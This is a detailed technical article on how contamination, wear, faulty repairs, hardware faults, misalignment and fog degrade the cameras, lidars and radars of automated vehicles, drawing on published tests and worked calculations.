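The figures do not establish the steady decline that Wan and colleagues see as the sensor's condition gets worse, because a broken lens and a leaf are different kinds of problem, not steps on one scale. The number of images also differs between the conditions, so the detector cannot have processed exactly the same scenes in each. With only 50 or 60 images per condition, harder scenes could account for some of the drop from 0.65 to 0.54, but they are less likely to explain the drop to 0.28. The test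 is good evidence that partly covering a camera can cut the detector's score by more than half while the camera still delivers images. It does not support a rule such as "clean the lens when dirt covers 10 per cent of it", which would require tests on the same scenes with graded amounts of dirt.

### Lidar light passes the cover twice

A lidar sends its laser pulse out through a cover and receives the echo through it as well, so any film weakens the signal twice. Suppose a film of dirt lets 80 per cent of the light through. The outgoing pulse keeps 80 per cent of its energy, and the returning echo keeps 80 per cent of what is left:

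0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If a film on a lidar passes 80 per cent of the light each way, the detector receives 64 per cent of the clean signal. For a surface wider than the laser spot, such as a wall, the echo weakens with the square of the distance. A wall that the clean lidar could just detect at 100 metres is now detectable only within 80 metres. A tall post narrower than the spot also reflects a smaller share of the pulse as the spot widens with distance, so its echo weakens with the cube of the distance. Its detection limit therefore falls less, from 100 metres to 86. A film that passes half the light each way leaves a quarter of the signal and halves the range for the wall.

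Water drops can bend a lidar beam as well as weaken it. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, simulated a laser shining through a plastic lidar cover onto a detector. The detector received 91 per cent of the power when the cover was dry, but only 10 per cent with a 1 mm drop in the beam, because the drop bent most of the light away.

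They also placed single drops on covers with four different coatings and measured how much of a flat target the lidar lost. The loss was greatest with the water-repellent (hydrophobic) coating, even though manufacturers sell this type to keep surfaces clean. Water forms almost half-round drops on it, and these bend the beam most strongly. On a surface that water wets easily, the drops flatten out and block less. The loss was smallest with a superhydrophobic coating, which repels water so strongly that rain normally bounces off within 20 milliseconds, which is shorter than one lidar scan.

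The ranking may change on the road. Pao and colleagues tested one drop at a time on a stationary, horizontal cover, with the target only 2.25 metres away. A car in the rain collects many drops, and the airflow moves them. In their simulation, a smooth, closed water film weakened the signal but caused no missing points. Wind and heavy rain make a film ripple, and the ripples deflect the beams in all directions.

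A layer of dirt or water on its cover can also make a lidar detect objects that aren't there. Some of the outgoing pulse reflects off the layer back into the detector. An echo from a cover 5 cm away returns after about 0.3 nanoseconds, and one from a car 30 metres away after about 200 nanoseconds. If the lidar reports only the first echo, it places an object right in front of itself and misses the car. If its software then discards such close echoes, the car is still missing from the data. *Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers* (2022) reports these unwanted reflections from dew, foam and artificial dirt on a single-beam lidar. Dew also blinded that sensor completely and almost blinded a spinning automotive lidar, so even a cover that looks only slightly misted can stop a lidar from working.

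Thick mud has an equally drastic effect. For *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, engineers drove through puddles on muddy off-road tracks in Nevada, and after one day the front lidar could detect almost nothing. They then applied mud to a lidar until its visibility matched that result and pointed it at a square target 1.5 metres wide. Echo strength fell by up to 95.1 per cent and the number of points by up to 99.9 per cent. The paper warns against concluding that lidar performs badly on muddy roads in general, because the test deliberately covered the whole window.

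### Radar and the water on its cover

Radar waves at 77 GHz are about 4 mm long and pass through a dry plastic bumper and most dust. Liquid water weakens them much more because its molecules turn with the wave's electric field and absorb its energy, and its surface reflects part of the wave. In *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation*, Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby (2006) identified a water film on the antenna or its cover as the main cause of weak radar performance in rain and snow, ahead of the precipitation in the air.

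Engineers give the loss in decibels (dB), where 3 dB halves the power and 10 dB leaves a tenth. The echo from an object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a 12 dB loss, which cuts the power to a sixteenth, halves the radar's range. Because the wave crosses the covering twice, a loss of 6 dB each way is enough to halve the range.

Researchers from Halmstad University and Volvo measured the losses for *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025). They put water, standard test dust and mixtures of both on a plastic plate. Water cost more than 20 dB in one direction where it lay thick, wet mud roughly 10 to 20 dB, and dry dust at most 3 dB. They then placed a muddy plate in front of a real radar, with a device that imitates the echo from an object 30 metres away, and repeated the measurement as the mud dried in an oven at 42 °C.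 The losses in this table cover both directions, and the last column follows from the fourth-power rule:

| Mud on the plate | Loss against clean plate | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16.5 dB | 39% |
| After 5 minutes of drying | 10.9 dB | 53% |
| After 10 minutes of drying | 7.0 dB | 67% |

The researchers report that mud this wet can make detection fail in some cases, even though the device imitated a very strong reflector, with a radar cross-section of 100 square metres. A pedestrian reflects far less and would disappear from the signal much sooner. The researchers used a mould to spread the mud in a layer 2 mm thick.

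The study seems to understate how much dry dust reduces the range. It gives a reduction of 10 per cent, but by its own formula, a signal loss of 3 dB each way reduces the range by about 29 per cent. However, the researchers point out that so much dry dust would hardly stay on a vertical sensor.

Ice disturbs radar less than water does because its molecules cannot turn as freely. The review *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites measurements in which an ice cover had no impact. It adds that a water cover can focus the rays in unwanted ways, which could make the radar misjudge an object's direction. A radar could therefore work through ice but lose range when the ice starts to melt.

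The thickness of a layer also affects how much radar signal gets through, because reflections from its front and back can reinforce or cancel each other. *The Influence of the Water-covered Dielectric Radome on 77GHz Automotive Radar Signals* calculates this effect for a water film on a bumper and compares the results with measurements from 75 to 85 GHz. This interference may explain why dried mud in the Volvo study let slightly more signal through than the clean plate at some frequencies above 79 GHz.

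Spray from a lorry can cover a car's camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause impairs several supposedly independent channels. The sensors' independence depends on what covers them. Dried mud can block a camera and a lidar while the radar loses only a few decibels. A smooth film of clean water weakens lidar only a little but can remove most of a radar's range. Fresh mud is the worst case because it contains enough dirt to block light and enough water to block radio waves.

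### Real dirt and generated dirt

Photographs of real dirt are slow to collect and label. For the soiling part of *WoodScape*, annotators outlined the dirty areas in 5,000 images from surround-view cameras. Such a photograph also doesn't show what the camera would have recorded through a clean lens. *TiledSoilingNet* describes an experiment that solved this with two cameras side by side, one with water dripping on its lens and one with a clean lens. *SoilingNet* (2019) argues that dripping water is a poor copy of rain, which hits the lens hard and splashes.

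Software can supply the missing clean image because it starts with one and adds dirt. *Let's Get Dirty* does this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become convincing. This produced Dirty WoodScape, an artificial companion to *WoodScape* in which the developers know exactly where the dirt is. But a convincing picture isn't necessarily physically correct. A real drop can bend in light from outside the camera's normal view, which the clean image doesn't contain. Generated dirt is therefore better suited to training a network on many variations than to measuring how many pedestrians a car misses.

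The gap between artificial and real corruption is larger for lidar, where a common artificial corruption is random noise. Noise disturbs points in all directions alike, whereas a splash of mud removes points in some directions and leaves the others intact. Jati, Molan and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAROC*, therefore dirtied a real 128-channel automotive lidar. They applied water, salt water, mud, dust, lubricant and foam, each at three levels (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2025, *False Confidence*). They recorded cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and reflectors at 5, 10 and 20 metres, and also recorded data while driving on the road with a dirty sensor.

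They then ran four detectors trained only on clean data from the KITTI dataset. Accuracy fell noticeably, and the detectors often reported objects that did not exist or missed real pedestrians. Some of the false reports had confidence scores as high as 0.9. In the camera tests in Virginia and at NIST, confidence mostly fell along with performance, which is more reassuring. With dirty lidar, a planner that acts on every report above a confidence threshold could brake hard because of oil on the sensor. Some of the errors may come from the training data, because KITTI was recorded with a different lidar on different streets. A comparison with detectors trained on clean data from the same 128-channel lidar would show how much the dirt itself contributes.

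### Washing, wiping, blowing and heating

A cleaning system usually starts when software recognises dirt on a sensor. It sprays washer fluid through a small nozzle, then has to remove the fluid and whatever it has loosened. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the options. The most common method of removal is a blast of air. A small wiper removes more because it touches the dirt, but it costs more to install, spoils the look of the car and wears out. Electric methods shake drops off with a vibrating element or change their shape with a voltage, but they also have durability problems. Heating elements can melt ice and dry off dew, but they leave dirt and salt behind.

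Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses several of these methods. According to its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), an automated system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear so the cars don't have to pull over. Waymo also reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The post gives no figures for how often a car had to stop with a blocked sensor, how long a wash takes, or how much area it leaves dirty. The snow mileage is also small compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo cites overall.

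Independent figures exist for a simpler system. Son and colleagues, several of them at the Korea Automobile Testing and Research Institute, sprayed 3.5 grams of dirty liquid onto the plastic window of a lidar. They washed the window for one second at 0.5 bar, blew air at it for one second at 2 bar, and measured the clean area in photographs. The liquid contained 10, 30 or 50 per cent dust, and they used five kinds of dust, including kaolin (a fine white clay) and Portland cement. They also tested artificial bird droppings and crickets fired from an air gun.

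With up to 30 per cent dust in the mixture, one wash removed fresh dirt from at least 94.5 per cent of the area for all five dusts. Almost all of the thickest kaolin mixture, however, stayed on the window even when fresh. Dirt was much harder to remove after five minutes under a heater. For artificial bird droppings, drying lowered the cleaned share by 62 percentage points. For Korean test dust, the cleaned share fell by 39 points between the 10 and 30 per cent mixtures, averaged over fresh and dried samples. The fresh samples hardly changed over that range, so almost the whole drop must come from the dried ones, and one wash can have cleaned little more than a quarter of a dried layer at 30 per cent.

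A second wash greatly helped with several of the stubborn mixtures, including Korean dust and bird droppings. Son and colleagues chose a weak wash to bring out differences between kinds of dirt, so a production system may well do better. They measured clean area rather than detection, which matters because the last 5 per cent of dirt could do little harm at the edge of the window but a lot in front of the laser.

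Cleaning takes time and fluid. The wash in this test took two seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres, and the fluid covers the sensor for part of that time. If several sensors monitor the same area, the car should therefore avoid washing them all at once. A hypothetical car with ten sensors, each needing 20 millilitres every five minutes on a salty winter road, would use 2.4 litres an hour and empty a five-litre tank in about two hours, or about one hour if dried dirt needs a second wash each time.

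Heating uses no fluid but can be slow. A layer of ice 1 mm thick on a window 5 cm square weighs about 2.3 grams. Warming it from −10 °C and melting it takes roughly 800 joules. A 10-watt heater needs about 80 seconds to do this, and longer in a cold wind. At 50 km/h the car covers more than a kilometre in 80 seconds. Until the meltwater runs off or evaporates, it can weaken a radar signal more than the ice did.

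Heat also dries mud. This helps a radar but makes the mud harder to wash off a camera or lidar, so it is better to wash first and heat afterwards. Washing can itself soil a lens, as *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* lists detergent foam among the substances that do so. Some deposits, such as tree sap, may never wash off, and the US road safety agency NHTSA has sponsored separate tests of lasting sensor degradation. Wiping harder isn't always an option either. In their laboratory, Pao and colleagues cleaned three lidar covers with soap and a microfibre cloth, but only rinsed the superhydrophobic one and shook it dry.

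## Wear, ageing, repair and misalignment

Washing does not remove scratches, which can build up over many years. The average light vehicle in the United States was 12.1 years old in 2021, whereas one supplier rates some of its long-range radars for 10,000 hours or ten years. Both figures appear in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study of lasting sensor degradation that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out for NHTSA. The institute placed imitations of wear and poor repairs in front of cameras, radars and lidars, and then on complete cars.

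They began with the literature and with interviews at four car makers, four suppliers and one association of repair businesses. They also searched repair shops and junkyards for worn parts, and found, for example, a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it. The finds were too few and too mild for a systematic test, so the researchers made their own samples on flat plastic sheets:

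| Sample | What it imitates | Versions, from low to high |
|---|---|---|
| **For cameras and lidars** | | |
| Sandblasted acrylic | Pitting and scratches | 1, 5 or 10 passes |
| Clear silicone sealant | Tree sap | Layers of about 0.5 to 2 mm, some with notches |
| Shellac | A coating that has hardened unevenly | 3, 6 or 12 coats |
| Film from heated plastic | Vapour from the car's interior | Three amounts of plastic |
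| Tint | Discoloured glass or plastic | Grey films and green filters |
| **For radars** | | |
| Body filler with metal mesh | A bumper repair | Three thicknesses |
| Epoxy, plain or with steel | A bumper repair | 1.6, 3.2 or 4.8 mm |
| Blacktop sealant | Road tar | 3.2, 4.8 or 6.4 mm |
| Spruce needles | Debris behind the bumper | Four densities |

Stowe and colleagues chose these samples from a larger set. In the first round, they pointed stationary sensors at a traffic cone, a person, a speed sign and a saloon, and scored each sample by how much it changed the sensor's output. They kept samples that had a strong effect and differed from one another. The score used the absolute size of a change, so strengthening an echo counted as much as weakening it by the same amount, and it did not account for how common the damage is. The later results can therefore show how strongly a bad repair may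 affect a radar, but not how many cars have such a repair.

After this round, the tests no longer included the person, because his clothes reflected little laser light and he was hard to detect. Leaving him out made the measurements easier, but it means that all the lidar and radar figures below are for a saloon car. The losses for a pedestrian could be considerably larger.

### 495 points, then 428, 454 and 303

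For the main tests, the researchers mounted two cameras, four radars and four lidars on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. One radar produces separate near and far scans, so they count it as two, making five radars in total. A second Impala was the target, and satellite positioning located both cars to within about 10 cm. In one manoeuvre, the test car closed in on the moving target and then dropped back. In the other, it wove from side to side as it approached the parked target.

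One of the lidars was a solid-state model, which scans forwards without a spinning head. With the target about 13 metres away, it returned these numbers of points from the car:

| Cover | Points on the car | Mean echo strength |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 495 | 29.6 |
| Sealant, low | 428 | 29.0 |
| Sealant, medium | 454 | 24.9 |
| Sealant, high | 303 | 27.2 |
| Tint, low | 172 | – |

The medium sealant returned more points than the low one, which is possible because the sealant is clear and bends the beams more than it absorbs them. Its curved edges and uneven surface act as weak lenses, which can turn one beam away from the target and another towards it. The shape of the surface may therefore matter as much as the sealant's thickness.

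Each count also comes from a single snapshot. Elsewhere the study reports 666 points for the same clean lidar at 13.05 metres, and 425 with the high sealant. The clean count differed by 171 points between the two snapshots, far more than the 26-point difference between low and medium sealant. The high sealant reduced the count by 39 per cent in one pair of snapshots and 36 per cent in the other, so that loss is believable, but the order of the low and medium samples may be due to chance.

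The same caution applies to the tint, which had the lowest count at 13 metres. Over the whole range of distances, the lightest sandblasting removed the most points of all the low-level samples. At 20 metres, for instance, the sandblasting reduced the count from around 270 to around 150. Tint is also difficult to judge by eye because lidars use infrared light, and a film may block much more of it, or much less, than its darkness suggests to the driver.

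Heavy sandblasting had the largest effect. With the most expensive lidar in the test, a 128-beam model, the number of points at about 13 metres fell from 2,050 to 62, and the mean echo strength fell from 24.1 to 4.9. Sixty-two points may still be enough to recognise a car. But if the number falls with the square of the distance, only about seven would be left at 40 metres, and in practice the weaker echoes would make the number fall faster.

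### Why damage can seem to help

Some samples appeared to improve the radars. Radar cross-section describes the strength of a reflection, here in decibels relative to a reflector of one square metre (dBsm). In the faster weaving test, the short-range 24 GHz radar measured the clean target at about −6 dBsm. The reading fell to about −18 dBsm with the medium version of filler and mesh, but rose to about +8 dBsm with a few spruce needles.

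The first change is a fall of 12 dB, enough to halve the radar's range if it came entirely from a weaker echo. (Stowe and colleagues call it an 82 per cent decrease, but 12 dB is a 94 per cent decrease.) The second is a rise of 14 dB, or a factor of 25, which the spruce needles could not have caused by amplifying the signal.

This is probably because the average includes only the echoes the radar still detects. Suppose a clean radar receives three echoes from a car, which are 20, 4 and 3 dB above its detection limit, an average of 9 dB. A patch of filler then weakens every echo by 5 dB. Two of them drop below the limit and the remaining one is 15 dB above it, so the average rises by 6 dB.

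A similar selection can reduce the mean position error, since the strongest echoes are usually the ones that come from the car. With this 24 GHz radar, the mean position error fell as the filler and mesh got thicker, and in one test the thickest version gave more detections than the thinner ones. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the damage filtered out weak signals and helped the radar's software find the vehicle.

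That may be true for one car on an empty track, but on a real street a pedestrian beside the car would be among the weak signals. For the lidars and the point-cloud radars, the researchers also used the target's satellite-derived position to draw a box around it and counted only the points inside. A production car doesn't have that position, so its perception software has to find the target first. Stowe and colleagues acknowledge that using the box could hide part of the damage.

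A sensor can also perform so poorly to begin with that wear makes no visible difference. The long-range 24 GHz radar failed to track the parked target in the faster weaving test even with no sample in front of it, so its results there do not measure the effect of degradation.

### Filler, paint and mesh

A front radar usually sits behind the bumper or an emblem, so filling a crack in the bumper changes the path of the signal, even if the repair looks perfect from outside.

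Metal mesh, which reinforces some repairs, is the worst material for radar. Radio waves generally do not pass well through holes smaller than their wavelength, which is 12.5 mm at 24 GHz and 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. The mesh in the study had holes of 3 to 4 mm. As expected, the 77 GHz radars were less affected than the 24 GHz ones, but they were still affected. Within 45 metres, filler with mesh significantly reduced the number of echoes for the short-range 77 GHz radar and for the near scan of the long-range one, as did both kinds of epoxy. The filler also contains talc, which absorbs water if left unpainted, and water strongly weakens radar signals.

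Beyond 45 metres, only the steel-reinforced epoxy still made a significant difference, and only for one radar's near scan. This does not mean that repairs matter less at long range. A clean radar receives few echoes from a distant car, so the count cannot fall by much, and an average over a wide range of distances can hide a delay in first detecting the car.

Even a new replacement bumper can slightly reduce a radar's range. In the first round of tests, a bumper from an independent seller lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB compared with the original part, which amounts to about 6 per cent less range. The bumper was 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker, and Stowe and colleagues think a poorer plastic could also have absorbed more moisture. The comparison included only one independent bumper, so it does not justify a general warning against such parts, but it does illustrate that a small amount of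 extra material can change a radar's signal.

The experts interviewed also mentioned extra coats of paint and different paint blends as causes. Several worried about dirt between the radar and the bumper, because the owner cannot see it and a car wash does not reach it.

### Looking through worn glass

Stowe and colleagues could evaluate only one of the two cameras in the driving tests, a common automotive model that outputs detected objects instead of images. Most samples did not change the farthest distance at which it detected the target car. With shellac, however, it failed to identify the car at all in nine runs, covering all three thicknesses in three of the four manoeuvres. The low version of the sealant clearly shortened the detection range in the faster weaving test. The film from heated plastic also shortened it in one test, though the camera still detected the car more than 100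 metres away.

The study attributes the failures to optical distortion, which shellac and sealant caused more than the other samples. This is plausible, because a wavy coating shifts and bends edges in the image, while scratches and tint mostly weaken them. The camera reports only objects, so the test cannot show whether the network failed to recognise the car or software rejected a poor image. The test also does not show that pitting is harmless, because a large car on an open test track is among the easiest objects to detect.

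Real pitting comes from sand and stone chips. Each pit scatters light over a wide angle, which leaves most of the image sharp but adds faint stray light across it. This stray light reduces contrast only slightly in uniform daylight, but much more when a bright source shines onto the glass. A lidar behind the same glass would be affected more, because its light passes through the pits twice.

Plastics in the cabin slowly give off vapour that settles on the inside of the cold windscreen as a film. The wipers cannot reach this film, and drivers might not clean it because a housing encloses the camera.

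Even an unworn windscreen can bend light. Glass with parallel faces shifts a ray slightly sideways but does not change its direction. If the thickness changes by 0.17 mm over 10 cm, the faces form a wedge of 0.1 degrees. This turns a ray that meets the glass at a right angle by about 0.05 degrees, and a slanted ray by more. Calibration after a windscreen replacement can correct a deflection that is the same across the image. Ripples, which deflect each part of the image differently, need a correction for each part. The experts in the study also listed replacement glass with an unsuitable coating among the lasting problems.

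### Complete cars with a bad sensor

In the final stage, Stowe and colleagues fitted samples to three production cars, each with a front radar and a windscreen camera. They covered the radar to test collision warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and the camera to test lane warning and lane keeping. For the braking tests, they drove towards a soft dummy car.

The results ranged from no effect to reduced performance to complete shutdown of the function. Manufacturers had told the researchers that an assistance system switches off when it detects that its sensors have degraded, and the tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. Some systems that combined camera and radar kept working even when one of the two sensors was completely out of action.

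The lane functions rely mainly on the camera. The researchers recorded how often the system detected the lane lines and gave warnings correctly with each sample. An example of an error is a car detecting neither line and giving no warning on the left.

A function that shuts down at least alerts the driver to a problem. One that carries on with a single sensor is more useful, but the driver may not know that it no longer has a backup. Three cars are too few to establish which response is typical. Makers combine sensors in different ways, so the same patch of filler could disable the function in one model and leave it apparently unaffected in another.

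### Ageing inside the sensor

The damage described so far was all on a surface in front of a new sensor. Researchers have published much less about how the sensor itself ages. Laser diodes lose power, receiver diodes deteriorate, and the mechanisms that move a lidar's beam wear out. Claims about the combined effect of these changes on a complete sensor are mostly assumptions.

Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors*, give three reasons for the lack of data on lidar ageing. Manufacturers treat their figures as sensitive, most researchers cannot afford to wear out several lidars, and there is no agreed procedure for ageing them. They built a test bench that heats and cools three Continental lidars between −10 and 85 °C while the sensors are running. One cycle takes six hours, so a thousand would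 take 250 days.

The bench turns the lidars in 5-degree steps past stripes that reflect 18, 50 and 80 per cent of the light. If the echo from one direction weakens over many cycles, this suggests that the laser has lost power in that direction. The bench also counts dead pixels, measures noise and distance errors, and checks whether the lidar's internal calibration has drifted. It records the laser's current and voltage as well, because a simple electrical measurement might later warn of a failing laser in a customer's car. Kettelgerdes and colleagues leave the ageing results to later publications, so their work does not show how fast a lidar declines.

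The effect of a given decline is easier to calculate. If a laser loses 20 per cent of its power, the echo also weakens by 20 per cent, and the range at which the sensor can detect a wall falls from 100 to 89 metres. This is about half the loss of range caused by a film on the cover that blocks 20 per cent of the light each way.

A dead pixel matters more in a lidar than in a camera. The lidar on the bench has 128 by 32 pixels, and at 25 metres each covers an area about 40 cm across. A pedestrian at that distance fills five or six of them, so one dead pixel among them removes nearly a fifth of the person. In a camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels and a field of view of 100 degrees, a pedestrian 50 metres away covers about 400 pixels. Software can also replace a known defective pixel with the average of its neighbours. A failed column of pixels is more serious, because it leaves a line through the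 entire image.

Wan and colleagues put automotive cameras through initial temperature cycles under LV124, a car industry test standard, and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. They then designed their monitoring for distinct faults and blockages rather than slow decline.

The result weakens the common assumption that every camera's image gets steadily softer with age. But temperature cycles do not reproduce sunlight, stone chips or ten years of vibration, and Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sensor optics lost sharpness or drifted out of calibration. A design based on this test could also fail to allow for slow wear on the windscreen, because the cameras in the heat chamber were not behind one, as they would be in an ageing car.

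Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, point to a gap in testing. Manufacturers test whether a sensor survives heat, shock and moisture, and they test the network, normally with data from undegraded sensors. These tests usually don't show how the network handles data from a sensor that survived but got worse. Each car also has its own history of exposure, so two cars of the same model may behave differently after some years. The Virginia Tech study fills only part of this gap, because it deliberately focused on the sensors and not the software that interprets their data.

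### One wrong bit

The computer that runs the network can also develop faults. A memory cell may fail with age, and radiation can flip a stored bit even in a new chip. The effect depends almost entirely on which bit is corrupted.

Many vehicle computers store each weight of a network as an eight-bit whole number. The number 3 is then stored as 00000011. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 2, which will hardly matter. If the first bit flips, it becomes −125 in the usual notation for negative numbers. The range is even wider with 32-bit floating-point numbers, where one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into 0.50000006 or into a 39-digit number.

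A wrong weight can affect parts of the image that mud on the camera would leave clear. Image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so an error in an early layer affects the whole image. The error lasts until the computer reloads the weights. Later layers may suppress it or pass it on to the object list, and there is no simple rule for which will happen.

But this kind of fault is much easier to detect than a hazy windscreen. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, which let it repair a single flipped one. The weights of an ordinary network should never change during a drive, so the computer can also calculate a checksum of all the weights from time to time and compare it with the correct value. This simple check doesn't work for a network that retrains itself in the car. An arithmetic unit that occasionally miscalculates leaves the weights intact,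 so finding it requires another method, such as doing the same calculation twice.

Memory and computing errors count as hardware faults under ISO 26262, and engineers include them in the failure rates for the vehicle's electronics. The examples above are calculations, however, and measuring how often an ageing car's computer changes a network's output would take data from many old cars.

### A third of a degree

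Misalignment needs no wear or fault in the sensor at all. On a flat road, a camera can estimate the distance to an object from the angle between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground:

d = h / tan(angle)

Here h is the height of the camera. With the camera at 1.4 metres and the object 50 metres away, the angle is 1.6 degrees. Now suppose the camera tilts 0.3 degrees upwards and the software doesn't know. The object appears lower in the image, the software calculates with 1.9 degrees, and the distance comes out as about 42 metres. With a downward tilt of 0.3 degrees it comes out as about 61 metres:

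| True distance | Camera tilted up by 0.3° | Camera tilted down by 0.3° |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18.6 m | 21.6 m |
| 50 m | 42.1 m | 61.5 m |
| 100 m | 73 m | 160 m |

For small tilts, the error is roughly the distance squared, times the tilt in radians, divided by the camera's height. Doubling the distance therefore roughly quadruples the error. A downward tilt is more dangerous than an upward one because it makes the car overestimate the distance ahead. Even the 0.05 degrees from the slightly wedge-shaped windscreen would change the distance estimate at 50 metres by about 1.5 metres.

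A load that lowers the rear of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase by 14 mm tilts the car by about 0.3 degrees. This is why workshops take heavy items out of the boot, inflate the tyres and fill the tank before they calibrate a camera. In the usual static procedure, they then place a target 3 to 6 metres in front of the car. If the target is 4 metres away and 2 cm too high, the calibration introduces an error of about 0.3 degrees. Some models also need a drive of 5 to 30 minutes on fairly straight roads with clear markings.

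Production cameras can supplement the formula with the apparent size of a car, the way lane lines converge, or the distance measured by radar. One expert in the Virginia Tech study said that the sensors' software continuously realigns them to compensate for small changes. This works for slow sagging within a set range, and a larger error should trigger a fault message. But the study also cites guidance from the American Automobile Association that a car may fail to detect a calibration problem and so give no warning. The association says that minor collisions, windscreen replacement, suspension repairs, a different tyre size and even roof repairs can disturb a sensor's aim, so inspection after any of these matters even when no warning light is on.

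Stowe and colleagues tested the effect of misalignment by moving a camera from one saloon to another of similar size, with a slightly different windscreen angle and mounting height. When they drove past a parked car at 15 mph (24 km/h), the camera misreported the car's position by a few metres in both directions. It placed the car too close, detected it later than before, and made larger errors at greater distances, as the formula predicts.

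However, the changed windscreen angle tilted the camera by a few degrees, and according to the formula, a two-degree tilt would change a distance estimate from 50 metres to 22 metres. The measured error was smaller, so the camera probably compensated for part of the tilt or used other cues. The two runs also differed slightly, because the driver weaved more widely in the second. The experiment is good evidence that moving a camera without calibration can shift the estimated positions of objects by metres, but it does not give a reliable error per degree.

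A sensor turned slightly to one side causes a different error. One degree shifts an object's measured position by 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane, at 100 metres. A car whose radar has this error could brake for a vehicle in the next lane or ignore one it is about to hit. According to the interviews, a sagging bracket or a minor knock can move a radar out of position without leaving visible damage on the car.

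### When the sensors no longer match

Combining a camera with a radar or lidar helps if one of them is blocked and detects little or nothing. Misalignment is harder to handle because the misaligned sensor still detects objects with normal confidence but puts them in the wrong place.

Before software can combine two detections, it has to establish that they belong to the same object. Wan and colleagues, for example, project the lidar's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and match them to the camera's boxes by distance and overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1.

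In a hypothetical system, a lidar and a camera both detect a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, and the software compares the boxes they place around her. She is half a metre wide, or 0.57 degrees in the image. If the camera has turned sideways by 0.3 degrees, the overlap between the two boxes (intersection over union) is only 0.31. For a car 1.8 metres wide at the same distance, it is still 0.75. If the software requires an overlap of 0.5, it matches the car correctly but treats the pedestrian as two separate objects, each detected by only one sensor. A system that discards such weakly supported objects could then lose a pedestrian whom both sensors had detected. An engineer who checked the alignment only with cars would not notice the problem.

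A very loose matching rule avoids this but may merge a pedestrian with the parked car next to her. Averaging the two distances doesn't solve the problem either. If the radar correctly measures 50 metres and the tilted camera estimates 42, an equal average gives 46 metres, which is worse than the radar alone. It is better to take the distance from the radar and the type of object from the camera, since each sensor is good at that task, but the software must still match the two detections first.

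A car with two sensors can detect that they disagree, but not always which one is wrong. Some misalignments also affect both sensors in the same way. If the rear wheels point slightly to one side after a bad repair, the car travels at a small angle to its own body. If that angle is half a degree, the camera and radar both place a vehicle 100 metres ahead almost 90 cm too far to the same side. Because the two sensors agree, the error shows up only when the car compares them with something else, such as its actual direction of travel.

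## Light and weather

Even a clean, new and correctly aligned camera can miss a pedestrian in bad weather or poor light. Fog, rain and snow weaken and scatter the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera. A low sun adds glare, and at night there is little light for the pedestrian to reflect.

### Fog takes its share of every metre

Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter light in all directions. Some of the light from the pedestrian's coat never reaches the camera, while the fog in between scatters daylight into the lens. Her dark coat therefore looks paler the farther away she is, until it is as grey as the fog behind her. The contrast C between an object and its background falls with distance x:

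C = C₀ exp(−bx)

Here C₀ is the contrast without fog, and b is how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. Visibility V is commonly defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left. Because exp(−3) is about 0.05, V is about 3/b, so a visibility of 100 metres means b is about 0.03 per metre.

At 50 metres in this fog, a camera keeps exp(−1.5) of the contrast, or 22 per cent. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice and keeps exp(−3) of its energy, or 5 per cent:

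| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

Fog weakens the lidar signal in addition to the normal weakening with distance. A wall that the lidar could just detect at 100 metres in clear air is detectable only within about 35 metres in this fog. Quadrupling the laser's power would double the clear-air range to 200 metres, but would raise the range in this fog only to about 48 metres.

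A film of dirt on a sensor weakens the signal from near and far objects by the same proportion, whereas fog affects near objects much less than far ones. Driving slowly therefore helps in fog, because a car that can stop within 25 metres only needs to detect objects that still have about half their contrast.

In fog at night, the camera loses its advantage over the lidar. Its light now comes from the car's headlights, so it must cross the fog twice, as the lidar's does, and the droplets just in front of the car light up brightly. A gated camera reduces this glow by sending out a flash and opening its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) cites a 2020 system that combined a gated camera with an ordinary camera, lidar and radar and scored 76.69 in heavy fog. Without the score in clear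 air, we can't tell how much the fog lowered the score.

### Raindrops, snowflakes and false echoes

A raindrop 2 mm across holds as much water as eight million fog droplets, but together those droplets block about 200 times as much light. For the same amount of water in the air, rain therefore lowers contrast much less than fog does. (Drops that land on the lens or windscreen are often worse than those in the air.)

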